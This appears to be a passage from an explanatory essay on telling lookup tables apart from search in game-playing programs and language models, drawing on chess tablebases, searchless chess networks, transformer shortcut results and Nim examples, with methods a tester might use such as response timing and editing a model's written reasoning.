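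Chess programs can also use tables of endgames that other programs have solved by working backwards from checkmate. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof counts 423,836,835,667,331 positions with seven pieces, whose results fit into 18.4 terabytes. In the longest of these endgames, the losing side can hold out for 1,034 half-moves (moves by one player) before a winning capture. A search would have to look extremely far ahead to find that win, which the table already contains.

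An eighth piece multiplies the number of positions by about 90. Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial eight-piece table for positions where a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. The table takes up 63 tebibytes, or about 69 terabytes. It covers only 1.3 percent of all legal eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endgames that occur in practice. At the same storage per position, a full table would need about 5,300 terabytes, and Lichess says a full table is "not on the horizon".

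Even these tables are not pure lookup. The seven-piece table uses about 0.35 bits per position, less than a yes-or-no answer would need, because its compression exploits patterns in the results. The eight-piece table stores distances to a win rather than moves. To pick a move, a player looks up the position after each legal move and chooses the quickest win. By the definition used here, that is a search one move deep that takes its evaluations from a table.

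The stored part of a program may hardly affect its results. In the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion*, a user reports 50,000 games between the chess program Stockfish and a copy of it with six-piece tables. The copy scored 50.18 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

For most of a chess game, no table exists and a search cannot reach the end. AlphaZero and Leela search part of the way, then use a value network to estimate the chance of winning from there. They also have a policy network, which suggests moves directly. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) compared versions of both programs in a tournament in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*.

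| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With 400 search simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search adds several hundred rating points to either Leela or AlphaZero, but Leela's value network alone plays almost as well as AlphaZero with search. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) reports a simple quantitative tradeoff of this kind in the game Hex, where more computation in training can replace computation during play. Training and search are not equally efficient, because a search only has to deal with the position on the board, while training has to prepare for every position that might come up.

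### Networks that imitate a search

A network can also learn to reproduce the results of a search. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes direct optimizers, which choose actions by evaluating them, from amortized ones, which learn a mapping from inputs to solutions. A later forum post, *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, argues that the two are ends of a spectrum.

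Leela's networks are partly amortized in this sense. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), they learn by the method AlphaZero introduced, in which the program plays against itself using tree search and the network learns to predict the moves the search ranks highest. Once trained, the network can suggest a move without the tree search, and one such network won all five of its games against a human player rated above 2100.

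Ruoss and colleagues tested imitation more directly. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one processor about 8,864 days. The team then trained a network with 270 million parameters and 16 layers to predict the estimates.

The network solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 95.6 percent for AlphaZero with 400 simulations. But in tournament games, AlphaZero with search was rated 171 points higher than the network. Stockfish, which the network imitates, was rated more than 400 points higher than the network at 50 milliseconds per move. A tester using only the puzzles would have missed most of these differences.

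Memorization cannot explain the network's success, since only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions were in its training data. The network's capacity is also too small. At the 3.6 bits per parameter described earlier, it could memorize about 1 billion bits, while storing 15.3 billion estimates at seven bits each would take 107 billion bits if they followed no pattern.

Ruoss and colleagues conclude that training can distill an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based algorithm into a network. But the training data contained only positions, moves and estimates, not the steps Stockfish took to reach them. Many algorithms could produce similar estimates, so the network may have learned heuristics that work differently from a search.

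The complete player still searches in a limited sense, though Ruoss and colleagues call it "searchless". It runs the network on each legal move, about 30 in a typical position, and picks the one with the highest estimate. They also trained a network to predict Stockfish's move directly, without estimating the result of each move. In a comparison of smaller models, the direct version solved 65.7 percent of puzzles and the one that scored every move solved 83.3 percent. Most of this gap seems to arise because scoring every move provides more training examples, not because the player compares moves.

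Ruoss and colleagues' player has a weakness in won positions. When Stockfish found a forced checkmate, they recorded a 100 percent chance of winning, whether the checkmate was three moves away or five. The network therefore gives several winning moves nearly the same score, and the player may switch between plans without finishing the game. To prevent this, they let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions.

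### Many steps in a few layers

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that a network with 16 layers can often imitate a procedure with hundreds of steps. The result covers machines that have a fixed number of states and read one symbol at a time. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can reproduce T steps of such a machine with a number of layers proportional to log T.

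Suppose, for example, that a program applying Nim's exclusive-or rule to 1,000 heaps has to find out whether one column of binary digits contains an odd number of 1s. It can read the digits in order, switching between "even" and "odd" whenever it reads a 1, which takes 1,000 steps. It can also combine the digits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds if it processes all the pairs in a round at once.

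The same method works for any machine with finitely many states. Each symbol maps every state to the state that follows it, and the maps for two consecutive symbols combine into one. A transformer can combine many such pairs within a layer.

For some machines, the number of layers does not have to grow with the input. One layer can check whether a column has an odd number of 1s by counting them all at once and converting the count to "odd" or "even". A machine that tracks five objects through every possible rearrangement probably has no such shortcut. Liu and colleagues prove that it has none of reasonable width unless a widely held conjecture about circuits is false.

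Their theorem does not show that a shallow network of feasible size can run every search. In the general construction, layer width grows with the square of the number of states. A search program with 100 bits of working memory can be in any of 2¹⁰⁰ states, so a network built this way would be impossibly wide. But a shallow network could still compare a modest number of moves in parallel, so having few layers does not rule out search.

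Liu and colleagues also trained small transformers on 19 such machines, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every machine, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99 percent accurate on new sequences of the same kind. Accuracy on the odd-or-even task fell when they changed the proportion of 1s. In their explanation, the network counts the 1s and then uses a learned link between each count and "odd" or "even", which fails for counts that were rare in training. On this account, the network uses a calculation followed by something like a small lookup table instead of a step-by-step procedure.

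*Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (2024) extends the theorem to more complex machines. It leaves open whether models trained on practical tasks use such shortcuts.

### Language models as collections of shallow circuits

The forum post about shallow circuits mentioned earlier applies a similar idea to language models. It describes them as giant lookup tables whose entries are short calculations, called shallow circuits, rather than finished answers. On this view, a model stores an enormous number of circuits that overlap in the same parameters. The model selects some of them through a quick, highly parallel process and combines their results.

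The post starts from the observation that language models have become very capable without pursuing their goals as ruthlessly as its author expected. The models often seem to try one strategy after another, and less often use the details of a failure to devise a complicated new plan. A stored set of strategies would explain this, but a search that generated poor candidates might look the same.

Readers objected that short calculations can combine into something quite different. A single logic gate is a very shallow circuit, but enough gates can carry out any program, including a search. Another reader argued that people's individual thoughts may likewise come from crude mechanisms but still combine to solve hard problems. The post concedes that long written reasoning complicates its account, and its author accepted that the conclusions were much more speculative than the model itself.

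Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, provides some evidence for simple stored patterns in language models. His rules predict the next word from a few preceding words, and a rule may ignore some of those words or treat them as interchangeable. The best-fitting rule agreed with the model's top prediction 79 percent of the time for a model trained on children's stories and 68 percent of the time for one trained on Wikipedia.

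But Nguyen picks the best rule for each piece of text after seeing the model's prediction, and he calls the result a description rather than an explanation. In Nim, an observer who could choose the rule after seeing each move would match every move of every program with 22 rules, each of which always gives a different one of the 22 possible answers. The match would therefore not show how a program chose its moves.

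*Against LLM Reductionism* objects to calling language models "just" massive lookup tables, because the phrase suggests that they only memorize and cannot generalize. The post about shallow circuits does not imply this, since a circuit that adds two numbers covers many more cases than a stored sum.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow makes a related point in *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025). A circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates for inputs of one length, so a problem with inputs of any length needs a family of circuits. The family is uniform if one easily computable procedure generates all its circuits. In a nonuniform family, the circuit for inputs of length 11 may have nothing in common with the one for length 10, so the family is like a lookup table that stores a separate program for each input length.

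Fortnow compares a trained network's parameters to nonuniform circuits, because long training finds the parameters in advance and a larger model gets new ones. He used to consider nonuniformity mainly a technicality, but the success of neural networks has persuaded him that it makes circuits far more powerful than he expected.

His rough model of a neural network is a circuit whose depth stays constant as the input grows. Mathematicians have not yet proved that nonuniform circuits of this kind can't solve problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to check. It would be astonishing if they could, but being "shallow" is not a proven limit on what a network can do. A reader questioned the assumption of constant depth because larger models tend to have more layers. The reply was that the theory is indeed hard to match to real networks, but that "shallow" can still mean hundreds of layers.

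### The case for two kinds

In the discussion under *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, one reader said that calculating and looking up lie on a spectrum. The reader's example was a program that finds the remainder when x is divided by N and then looks up the answer for that remainder.

Nim has a series of such programs. Suppose a program only has to determine whether the player to move can win. A full table needs 512 rows. If the program first takes the exclusive-or of two heaps, it needs only 64 rows, one for each combination of that result and the third heap. If it takes the exclusive-or of all three heaps, it needs only eight rows, seven of which are marked "win".

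Harwood replied that a lookup table differs in structure from a direct calculation, because each input has its own row. Taking the remainder merges many inputs, so the program as a whole no longer has this property. Harwood seemed to concede that whole programs differ by degree when he said that such a program does "some degree" of actual computation. But he also pointed out that the reader had described the program by separating the part that calculates from the part that looks things up.

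I find this the best argument for a difference in kind, and it

 also applies to the search with 84 stored positions. A drink can contain any proportion of water and alcohol, but they are still two substances. Similarly, the Nim program compares moves above the boundary and looks up results below it, wherever the programmer puts the boundary.

As the heaps get larger, a full table needs an entry for every new position, while the search program stays almost the same length. Harwood's bound on tables and Choi's measure of intelligence are both based on this difference in growth.

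A new goal also affects search and heuristics differently. *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* (2022) notes that AlphaGo relies heavily on learned estimates but is still fundamentally a direct optimizer. It argues that the distinction matters for safety because a direct optimizer with enough computing power can depart arbitrarily far from its past behavior.

In a mixture, however, a small store can remove this flexibility. Suppose the programmer reverses the goal in the program with 84 stored positions. The line that sets the goal applies to the empty table, which is one of the stored positions. The search always reaches a stored verdict before it would use the new line, so the program plays exactly as before in all 512 positions and makes the same 72 mistakes as the full lookup table.

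Only eight of the stored verdicts are wrong under the new goal, those for positions where no heap has more than one counter. Correcting these eight bits makes the program play perfectly in the 428 positions where it searches. In the stored positions, the programmer still has to rewrite 48 moves.

### Four scales instead of one label

Another reader in the same discussion said that almost all real programs mix calculation and lookup, and that which algorithm a program uses usually matters more than whether we call it a table. Harwood saw no substantive disagreement. A tester can apply this point by asking separately how a program's size grows, how its work grows, how many candidates it compares, and what it does when its goal changes.

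| Nim program | Size as heaps grow | Work on larger positions | Moves compared | After the goal is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Almost constant | Grows exponentially | Legal moves, until one wins | Adapts at once |
| Full table | One entry per position | Constant | None | Needs new entries |
| Exclusive-or rule | Almost constant | Grows with the number of digits | None | Needs an extra clause |
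| Search with 84 stored positions | Almost constant | Constant up to six counters, then exponential | None up to six counters, then as in the search | Needs corrected entries |
| Search that saves results | Constant code, growing store | Large at first, then constant | As in the search at first, then none | Needs an empty store |

The program with 84 stored positions is close to the search in size but responds to a new goal the way the table does. The exclusive-or rule is also similar in size to the search, but it compares about as many moves as the table. No single scale from "table" to "search" would put all five programs in a sensible order.

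Ruoss and colleagues' chess player is also hard to place on a single scale. It estimates the value of every legal move and compares them, but only one move deep. Choosing the lowest estimate instead of the highest would make it play to lose, but making it protect its queen above all else would require new estimates and probably more training.

### What response times can add

A tester can learn how a program's work grows by timing its answers. With a single heap, the program with 84 stored positions needs one lookup for up to six counters, then 8 steps for seven counters, 16 for eight and 32 for nine. The tester can detect this change from the response times but not from the moves. Repeating a question can also expose a search that saves its results, because the second answer comes much faster.

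These measurements are less useful if a programmer has added false delays. Even without such delays, slower answers do not always indicate search. A program that reads a table from the top takes longer to reach later rows. Lookup times also vary for Lichess's eight-piece table, because the server first looks up the position based on a guess about which side is winning, and has to look again from the other side if the guess is wrong. A draw always takes two lookups, so it may take longer than a win even though the server has not analyzed it any further.

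The tester should therefore predict which questions would be slow for a particular search. From 0, 1, 2 the Nim search examines ten positions, but from 2, 1, 0 it examines only six, because the winning move is the first it tries. Reversing the heaps saves the exclusive-or rule at most two quick checks and saves a direct lookup nothing. This pattern is better evidence of search than slowness alone, though the tester would need many timings to detect such small differences.

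Timing gives no such evidence about a single pass through a network of fixed depth. Leela's network represents future moves, but it takes as long when checkmate is one move away as when it is five, so its response time is as constant as a table's. Ruoss and colleagues' player takes no longer when a position is harder to judge, though it does take longer when there are more legal moves if it evaluates them one by one.

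A tester can look at accuracy instead. If a network makes more mistakes as solutions get longer, it may be running out of layers, but longer solutions may also be rarer in its training data. Ruoss and colleagues trained networks of different depths with the number of parameters held fixed, and puzzle accuracy was 79.5 percent with 8 layers, 81.3 percent with 16 and 79.5 percent with 32. More layers allow more steps in sequence, so the lack of improvement after 16 is evidence against a search that keeps going deeper with each layer. The evidence is weak because the deeper networks also had narrower layers.

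### What written steps change

When a language model writes out its reasoning, each new word requires another pass through the network. The amount of computation can then vary with the problem, and a tester can measure it by counting words. But a long answer doesn't necessarily involve search. To work out whether a column of digits has an odd number of 1s, a model may write "odd" or "even" after each digit, which takes 1,000 steps for 1,000 digits but involves no comparison of candidates.

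Liu and colleagues found that written steps can change which algorithm a network learns. They trained transformers to write down the machine's state as they went, and made them give more weight to recent symbols. These networks learned to update the state one step at a time. Unlike the networks that had learned shortcuts, they stayed perfectly accurate on longer sequences and when the proportion of 1s changed. The models were small and trained on artificial tasks, so the result does not show that a large language model's written steps describe how it reaches its answers.

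The text may also leave out much of the computation. Readers pointed out in the discussion of shallow circuits that a language model can use the internal activations from earlier words as well as the words themselves. Its answer might already be fixed before it writes a list of alternatives, in which case the list has no effect on the answer.

A tester can check for this by editing the text. Suppose a model considers the Nim position 5, 6, 7 and writes that taking four counters from the first heap leaves the opponent in a lost position. The tester changes "lost" to "won" and lets the model continue. If it goes on to consider other moves and takes four counters from the second heap, it is probably using the written verdicts to choose. If it still takes four from the first heap, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the verdicts or noticed the mistake.
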